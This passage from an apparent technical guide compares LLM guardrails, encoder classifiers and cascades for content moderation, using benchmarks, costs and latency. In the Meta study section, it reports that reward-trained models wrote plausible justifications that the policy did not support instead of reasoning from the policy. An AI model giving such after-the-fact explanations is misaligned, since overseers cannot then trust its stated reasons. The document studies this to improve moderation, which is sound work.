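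The audit appears to use the same random posts as ModerationBench. It found that Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts, for an F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.22 in the model tests. The posts missing from the model tests seem to have included three violations that Bluesky had caught. All six labels came from Bluesky's automated system, out of 10 violations in the categories it covers. Human moderators had caught none of the other 17.

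ModerationBench compares models that process every post with Bluesky's system, which mostly checks text only after a complaint. It does not directly test a BERT-style classifier, because neither part of Bluesky's system is a text classifier and the researchers did not train one. Bluesky's log would provide plenty of training examples, including about 220,000 posts labelled "rude" in 2025, but the labels are noisy. When Singh and colleagues checked a sample of the "rude" posts, they agreed with only 51% of the labels, partly because nearly all of these posts were replies and the annotators could not see the posts they were replying to.

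The audit also examined 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, a relevant score fell short of its fixed threshold. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score to a concept that Bluesky's program ignores, such as cleavage. Bluesky could catch posts like those 14 by adding a rule to the program, without retraining anything, but this only works for concepts that Hive already scores.

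### Longer policies and past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues tested four versions of the policy. The shortest had only the label descriptions, and the others added the rationale, the enforcement details or both. The enforcement details helped most, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%. Few verdicts changed between versions. Gemma gave the same verdict under all four on 95% of the random posts, and Qwen on 96%. But when fewer than 3% of posts are unsafe, removing even a few false flags can raise precision a lot.

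Part of the gain may come from how the researchers labelled the posts. They worked from Bluesky's short definitions but added their own rules, such as treating strong language as safe when it has no target. The enforcement details contain a similar exception for crude language about a situation or object, so adding them to the prompt may have brought it closer to the rules the researchers used for labelling.

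The result suggests that models use the longer text, but it doesn't show whether they would follow a changed rule, because the researchers never replaced a Bluesky rule with a different one. Much of the policy also forbids content that a model would probably classify as harmful anyway, such as threats and graphic violence.

The researchers also replaced the policy's rationale and details with examples of past decisions. The prompts kept the label descriptions and added ten posts that Bluesky had given each label, plus ten safe posts from organisations. For the downloadable models, they split the labels across three prompts, each with ten safe posts. With the most typical posts for each label as examples, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts and GPT-5.6 reached 0.42, both within 0.01 of their scores with the full policy. Gemma's score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because it wrongly flagged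 many more posts, although it found 92% of violations instead of 67%.

Across ten models, examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review led to false flags on 28.7% of harmless random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. This seems to conflict with the results from Reddit and Xiaohongshu, where similar past decisions helped. One likely reason is that the Bluesky prompts contained at least two violations for every safe example, and the safe ones came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. An ordinary sarcastic reply would therefore resemble several posts labelled "rude" and none labelled safe. Many of those "rude" labels were also doubtful. "Rude" accounted for 43% of all false flags in these experiments.

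Examples also cost more, because each prompt includes many extra posts and images. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost $41 with the full policy and $113 with typical examples. For GPT-5.6, the cost rose from $63 to $2,001. Gemma's speed fell from about 49 posts a minute to about 10.

Operators who use a commercial model are also subject to its provider's own safety rules. When the prompt contained examples, Gemini's service refused to process 11.4% of the moderated posts, most often sexual ones. When it contained the written policy, refusals never exceeded 0.7%. GPT-5.6 refused none of the requests with examples.

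### Two specialised guardrails

Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a fixed-taxonomy guardrail, and Shieldstral, a policy-adaptive one. They compared each with a general model from the same family.

| Model | Policy | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
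| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 did respond to the new policy. Its false flags on random posts fell from about 104 to 62, and the share of safe posts it flagged dropped from 15% to 4%. But it still missed half of the violations among the random posts. On the moderated posts, it often cleared insults and nudity that moderators are supposed to label under Bluesky's policy. This fits the earlier evidence that training on a fixed taxonomy makes a model less responsive to other rules.

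Shieldstral, by contrast, found nearly every violation but flagged a third of all random posts. It may have flagged so many largely because the researchers asked it ten questions about each post, one per kind of harm, and counted the post as unsafe if any answer reached the default threshold. If each question wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts, independently of the others, ten questions together flag about 34% of them. A higher threshold might have removed many of these false flags, though with somewhat lower recall.

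The researchers call the general models the guardrails' base models, but the models in each pair differ greatly in size. Shieldstral has three billion parameters and Mistral Small has 24 billion. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, far fewer than Llama 4 Scout. The gaps in F1 therefore reflect both specialised training and smaller size. The researchers did not test gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, so the results provide little evidence about policy-adaptive guardrails in general.

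### Training on a platform's own policies

Llama Guard and Shieldstral are meant for many operators. A platform can instead train a general model on its own policies, as Liu and colleagues did at Meta in 2025. They used three moderation tasks from Meta's products and put the policy in the prompt. Their models had seven or eight billion parameters.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used for DynaGuard. GRPO with a few hundred labelled examples often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. In one task, they ran the untrained model six times on each of 677 examples and kept the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

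This could shorten the wait after a policy change if the few hundred posts that Meta's policy staff label at the start are enough to retrain the model. But Liu and colleagues did not revise a policy and test the trained model on the new version. They also compared reinforcement learning only with fine-tuned LLMs, so the results don't show how many labels an encoder classifier would have needed.

When training rewarded only correct verdicts, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and had almost no content. Fine-tuning the model before this training kept the explanations orderly, but they increasingly contained claims that the policy did not support. The model was producing plausible reasons for a verdict instead of using the policy to reach one.

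To counter this, the researchers added one reward for adequate length and another for reasoning that met a list of criteria, as checked by an LLM judge. On one task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 of 0.47 when rewarded only for correct verdicts and correct format, and 0.60 with the two added rewards. The test was small and the 95% intervals overlap (0.40 to 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.70), but another model improved by about as much.

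Reasoning also makes it harder to set a useful threshold. After writing out its reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer, so the probability it gives for a violation is close to 0 or 1. A platform then has few intermediate scores to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. One remedy is to generate several lines of reasoning and average the scores. Another is to have the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the content, and then give a final verdict. In one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, this second method raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%.

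### One policy, several verdicts

Two models given the same policy can still disagree. On ModerationBench's moderated posts, Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label, with an agreement of 0.78, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Majumdar and colleagues asked both models to quote the parts of the policy that supported each verdict. Gemma labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen cleared it, citing the policy's protection for provocative political opinions.

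The models cited each rule at more similar rates when they chose the same label (rank correlation 0.82) than when their labels differed (0.58). Of the policy's 177 rules, 40% were never cited by either model. This doesn't necessarily mean they ignored those rules, since the policy also covers matters such as copyright and spam, which the test's nine labels do not. The models quoted the rules after giving their verdicts, so the citations may be after-the-fact justifications, like the explanations in the Meta study.

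Two of the researchers then judged whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither was right in each disagreement. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.25 when they judged which model had better supported its verdict from the policy. When one model labelled a post rude and the other called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better verdict in just 40% of cases. For many of these posts, the policy allows more than one reasonable verdict, but a benchmark with one correct label per post still counts one of the models as wrong.

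Rewording a policy can also change verdicts, even if its meaning stays the same. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. They wrote the same policy in several styles and had GPT-4o-mini sort the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy one. A concise version and one with altered punctuation were almost equally accurate, at 78.97% and 78.90%, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests.

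Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but it still affected their results. Among the most capable models tested, a version of the policy written for human annotators gave about five points higher accuracy on hate than the version with bullet points, though average accuracy was nearly the same. Tidying up a policy could therefore unintentionally change how strictly the platform enforces one of its rules. Palla and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and recording every change to the prompt. They also found that adding facts and examples to the policy usually improved accuracy, as the enforcement details did on Bluesky. Extra length seems to hurt accuracy when it adds no information.

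Encoder classifiers take no prompt, but retraining one on the same data can also change its verdicts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, a BERT-family model, 40 times, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 classifiers that performed about as well as a published one and ran them on four datasets. For 34% of the texts, at least one classifier disagreed with the others. In a second experiment, with 16 classifiers trained on other data, the figure was 24%.

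Those percentages overstate what an operator would notice after retraining once, because they count a text even if only one of the 35 classifiers labelled it differently. On average, two classifiers disagreed on 8.3% of texts in the first experiment and 6.9% in the second. The datasets were also unusually hard, with a lot of veiled abuse and posts written to fool classifiers. But Gomez and colleagues also found disagreements on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously, so ambiguous content explains only part of the problem.

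## Where trained classifiers still win: labels, speed and cost

The Bluesky tests did not include a text classifier trained on the platform's own labels. When a rule rarely changes, such a classifier is the strongest alternative to an LLM guardrail. It can be more accurate, and it usually costs much less to run.

### When labels are plentiful

In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform the guardrail when it works directly from the policy, and suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The claim is credible because it counts against OpenAI's own product, but OpenAI gives no scores and does not say what kind of model the classifiers were.

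One likely reason is that labels contain decisions the written policy leaves out. A policy may ban "excessive" self-promotion without saying how much is excessive, and thousands of labelled posts show how much moderators allow. This partly explains why BERT classifiers beat ChatGPT at predicting removals on Reddit. But an LLM can learn from labels too, as Meta's experiments showed. OpenAI's comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of labels than for any one type of model.

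Small encoders have long done well on fixed categories of harm. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned encoder with about 67 million parameters performed comparably to the seven-billion-parameter Llama Guard on the AEGIS safety benchmark. Matching Llama Guard means less now that stronger guardrails exist. On a later version of AEGIS, *AdaGuard* reports an F1 of 72 for Llama Guard 3 and 85 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Encoders have also improved, and one encoder, GLiGuard, now comes close to the best large guardrails on average.

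*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT-type models with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tasks outside moderation, such as sorting news stories by topic. The encoders matched or beat the prompted LLMs, with much lower latency and cost. Encoders are best suited to tasks like these, where the labels never change.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) reports that fine-tuning compact guardrails often takes more than a million labeled examples, though Google used only 10,500 for ShieldGemma. A cheaper method is to use an existing model, unchanged, to turn text into vectors and train only a small classifier on them.

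### Time per verdict

An LLM processes the policy and the post in a single pass, but it needs another pass for each token it generates after the first. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning therefore spends most of its time on the reasoning. *AdaGuard* timed several guardrails on the same four data-centre GPUs. The F1 scores in the table come from the paper's own test of custom policies.

| Model | Tokens generated | Average time | F1 |
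|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3 | 0.8 seconds | 73.7 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1 | 1.3 seconds | 71.2 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 58 | 2.3 seconds | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 151 | 6.7 seconds | 79.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 199 | 8.1 seconds | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 570 | 22.1 seconds | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 1,600 | 63.0 seconds | 77.7 |
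| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 116 | 2.6 seconds | 86.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard rules | 669 | 7.5 seconds | 88.2 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 1,069 | 11.6 seconds | 88.2 |

gpt-oss-safeguard generates about 25 tokens a second, so 570 tokens take about 22 seconds. At the highest setting it took a minute per item and was less accurate than at the lowest, so an operator should not assume that more reasoning is better.

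In the GLiGuard test, the encoder took 26 to 73 milliseconds, about a quarter to a third as long as ShieldGemma generating one token. The table has no encoder, but in it gpt-oss-safeguard took 6 to 48 times as long as the one-token ShieldGemma. The two tests used different hardware and model sizes, so these ratios give only a rough idea of how much faster an encoder is than a model that reasons.

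*AdaGuard* derives its policies from public safety taxonomies, so the F1 scores it reports are weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar rules. Llama Guard 3 scored 73.7 in that evaluation but only 13.1 on DynaBench.

A policy-adaptive guardrail can also answer with one token. In ROOST's tests, CoPE-B, the successor to CoPE, gave verdicts in well under a second on widely available GPUs, even with a long policy. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway has built CoPE-B into a system that checks live AI-generated video. A review takes less than half a second on average, so a viewer may glimpse prohibited content before the stream stops.

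According to *CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's description of its model, CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. This makes it about as fast as a model with four billion parameters. The operator still has to hold all 25.2 billion in memory, which takes about 52 gigabytes and requires an 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller version of BERT needs less than half a gigabyte.

In Zentropi's own test, CoPE-B had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.78 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.52 for Llama Guard 4. The policies were new but covered the same areas of harm as CoPE-B's training data. F1 on sexual content fell from 0.95 with the first CoPE to 0.81 with CoPE-B. Zentropi advises customers who upgrade to recalibrate their thresholds and revise their policies against labelled examples, so an operator who chooses a guardrail to avoid retraining will still need some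 labels.

### Reasoning only on hard rules

AdaGuard saves time by writing out its reasoning only for rules that are hard to apply to the post. It marks each rule as low or high difficulty for that post, and gives only a verdict on the low ones. Suppose someone on the game forum asks which controller macros count as cheating. The post is clearly not a threat, but deciding whether it breaks the rule on cheating tips takes some thought.

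The researchers created the difficulty labels for training by measuring how often three models agreed on each pair of text and rule. After they fine-tuned AdaGuard on these examples, it reasoned about fewer than 1% of rules when reasoning was optional. They then trained it further with a form of GRPO. Each time the model chose to reason about a rule, the training program also collected a verdict without reasoning and compared the two verdicts.

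| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Basic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 (+0.8 if the rule was easy) |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

Another reward penalised the model for skipping the reasoning on a hard rule. When the researchers left out the comparison in the table, the model soon reasoned about nearly every rule.

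The finished AdaGuard model used reasoning on 32% of the rules in the test. It was as accurate as when it reasoned about all of them and took about a third less time. Turning reasoning off entirely cut the time from 7.5 seconds to 2.6 and lowered F1 by only 1.6 points. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts on which the model used it but turned about 17% from right to wrong. An operator with mostly clear rules may do just as well with reasoning turned off.

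### Several rules in one pass

Jev, one of the two models tested on PluRule with past decisions, popularised models that choose among preset options instead of generating text, now called decision models. In October, these models received more than a quarter of the AI requests on Vercel's router, a service that directs requests to different models, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026).

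PolicyLM is a moderation decision model from the company Musubi. According to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, its 1.7-billion-parameter version scores a post against several categories of the operator's policy in one pass, fast enough for live chat.

Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, which reproduces Musubi's description of a smaller version, explains the method. The operator writes a name and one or two lines of rules for each category. The game forum might use "Cheating tips: explains how to cheat in the game" and "Spoilers: reveals how the story ends". As in GLiGuard, a marker precedes each category, and the model turns each marker's vector into a probability. By default, the system flags the post if any custom category scores at least 0.115. The policy and the post share a limit of 2,048 tokens, so a policy as long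 as Bluesky's would not fit.

Musubi warns that PolicyLM-1B's verdicts depend mostly on the content, so editing a single rule doesn't reliably change them. Musubi recommends sending flagged posts to a person or a stronger model instead of removing them automatically. The warning is about the smaller model, and an operator would have to test whether the larger one has the same weakness.

According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), when an LLM is asked about several policies at once, its answer about one can influence its answer about the next, but asking separately requires running the model once per policy. Zentropi says it trained its own decision model, CoPE-B-S1, to keep the answers independent, though it still suggests rerunning doubtful cases individually before a sensitive action.

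Zentropi also processes a policy once and reuses the result for every post. This works in an LLM that processes text from left to right, because the vectors for a policy at the start of the input don't depend on the post that follows. A BERT-style encoder must process the policy again with every post because its vectors depend on the text on both sides, so it loses some of its speed advantage when policies are long.

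### What a million posts cost

Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists prices for several hosted models beside their scores on the company's own test of "steerability", or how well a model follows the policy it receives. The last column estimates the daily cost of a million posts, assuming a 500-token policy and 50 tokens per post.

| Model | Steerability | Price per million tokens | Cost per day |
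|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 | $1,375 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01 | $5.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 | $16.50 |
| Jev | 0.622 | $0.042 | $23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 | $2,750 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 | $99 |

The estimate covers only the policy and the post, so any reasoning costs extra. Zentropi designed the test and sells CoPE-B-S1, so the small gap between that model and GPT-5.4 needs an independent check. Llama Guard 4's score is easier to believe because the model also scored close to zero in Song and colleagues' paired test on images.

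If the prices hold, cost is no longer a strong argument against applying a written policy to every post, though it is still a strong argument against using the largest models for all of them. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, finds that mid-sized models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash are competitive with the leading models at a much lower cost, and suggests using them for most routine traffic.

### Cascades at OpenAI and DoorDash

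In a cascade, a small, fast model screens everything and passes selected items to a slower one. OpenAI uses this design with Safety Reasoner, its internal guardrail. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall flag relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. In some cases this review runs in the background, so users don't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in afterwards. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI does not report how many violations the small classifiers miss.

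*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the delivery company DoorDash screens messages between customers and couriers. At first, a free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast LLM judged the rest, leaving 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise LLM. That model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content, and DoorDash used the scores to decide how to respond.

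After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers. The classifier now handles 99.8% of messages alone, most of them in under 300 milliseconds. Messages that go on to the LLM can take up to three seconds.

Pereira gave different figures in a 2026 talk, also called *SafeChat*. He said "less than 10%" of messages went to the LLM, and LLM calls took 2 to 10 seconds on average. With four million messages a day, 0.2% is 8,000 LLM calls and 10% is 400,000, so the difference matters for the bill. Either way, the LLM handles a small minority of messages.

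DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by half since the launch. This before-and-after comparison covers the whole system, which also blocks messages and lets people cancel orders, so it doesn't show whether the cascade catches more abuse than a classifier or an LLM would alone.

The talk also describes a failure in which some users sent abuse in abbreviations and the small classifier scored the messages as safe. The LLM never received these messages, so it couldn't have caught them even if it understood the abbreviations. DoorDash learned of the problem when cases reached its safety staff. Engineers then had to find enough examples of abusive abbreviations to retrain the classifier, which has now gone through nine rounds of training.

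### Why a new rule can fail in a cascade

A new rule can cause the same failure on a much larger scale. Suppose a site for book fans receives a million posts a day, and a toxicity classifier passes the 5% with the highest scores, 50,000 posts, to an LLM. The site then bans spoilers, which appear in about 10,000 posts a day, and adds the rule to the LLM's prompt.

If spoilers are unrelated to toxicity, about 5% of them are among the posts with the highest toxicity scores. The LLM therefore receives 500 spoilers, and the other 9,500 stay up without any check against the rule. For the whole system,

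recall = share of violations passed to the LLM × recall of the LLM.

If 5% of spoilers reach the LLM and it recognises 90% of them, the system's recall is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. A perfect LLM would raise this to only 5%. The share that reaches the LLM is even smaller if spoilers are politer than the average post.

Staff could easily miss the problem, because the LLM would still catch 90% of the spoilers it receives. Lowering the classifier's threshold would hardly help, because reaching 80% recall would mean sending 89% of all posts to the LLM, and the cascade would save almost nothing. OpenAI's cascades avoid this problem when the small classifier looks for the same subject as the policy, since violations should then score high.

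### Getting violations past the screen

The most direct solution is to replace the toxicity classifier with a screen that takes the rule as input, such as a decision model with a low threshold. Suppose it passes 10% of posts, including 95% of the spoilers. With the same LLM, recall rises to 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, but the site makes twice as many LLM calls. If the screen decides mostly from the content rather than the rule, as Musubi says PolicyLM-1B does, it may still miss spoilers as the toxicity classifier did.

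Random sampling shows roughly how many spoilers the screen misses. Suppose the site keeps the toxicity classifier, which clears 950,000 posts each day, and sends a random 1% of those to the LLM. Those 9,500 posts will contain about 95 spoilers, and the LLM will find about 86 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts, it adds about 188 false flags, so staff have about 274 posts to check. Multiplying the confirmed spoilers by 100 gives an estimate of 8,600 missed per day. The sample catches few of the spoilers, but staff learn of the failure on the first day, without waiting for complaints.

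The site can also use the LLM to label training data for a new classifier. To find 1,000 spoilers in a random sample, the LLM would have to judge about 111,000 posts, which would cost about $150 at the GPT-5.4 price above, not counting any reasoning. At the same error rates, it would also produce about 2,200 false flags. Staff should check the flagged posts before training, which means reading about 3,200 posts instead of 100,000. The new classifier can then screen every post cheaply until the rule changes again.

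The sample has to include posts that the old screen cleared. If the site trained only on its existing logs, most spoilers would be labeled safe. DoorDash had a related problem with its first training set, which came from complaints. People complain mostly about severe abuse, so the classifier learned to give scores close to 0 or 1. Labels from a slower moderation service supplied the cases in between.

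### Choosing a design and testing it

The guide that Ponak and colleagues introduce, published by ROOST and Musubi in October 2026, suggests four questions for choosing a model: how accurate it is on the operator's own policy, what it costs at the operator's scale, how fast it is, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers when a single model is better than a cascade. For the situations discussed here, reasonable starting points are:

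| Rule | Labels | Review | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Tens of thousands | Live | Trained encoder classifier |
| Stable | Tens of thousands | Delayed | Trained classifier, with an LLM for uncertain scores |
| Stable | Few | Live | One-token guardrail or decision model, while staff collect labels for a classifier |
| Changing | Few, or made under an old rule | Live | One-token guardrail or decision model that passes a rule-change test |
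| Changing | Few, or made under an old rule | Delayed | Guardrail that reasons, with staff checking a sample |

A small site may not need a cascade. With 5,000 posts a day and the same policy length, sending every post to GPT-5.4 would cost about $7 a day, excluding reasoning tokens.

Whatever the design, the operator can begin with a test that takes less than an hour. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), a workshop held with Musubi, asked participants to bring their rules on one topic and three to five examples with answers they were confident about. The plan was to run the same examples through several open models and see where the models disagreed with the participant or with each other. A disagreement can come from a weak model or from a rule that two people would interpret differently.

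The game forum should test how its moderation system handles a rule change. It could use the tip about seeing through walls, a complaint about cheaters, a private bug report and a question about controller macros, and run them under both the original rule and an edited version that reverses some of the correct answers. In a cascade, the posts should start at the first screen, because testing only the LLM would miss failures like DoorDash's.

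A few examples can expose a misread rule but can't measure accuracy. A model that is right only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of getting five out of five examples right. Pereira recommends about 1,000 human-checked examples before relying on a model in production. DoorDash tried asking reviewers for more, but they stopped answering carefully. If only 1% of posts break the rule, a random 1,000 will contain about ten violations, so the forum should add known violations to measure recall and use the random posts to count false flags.
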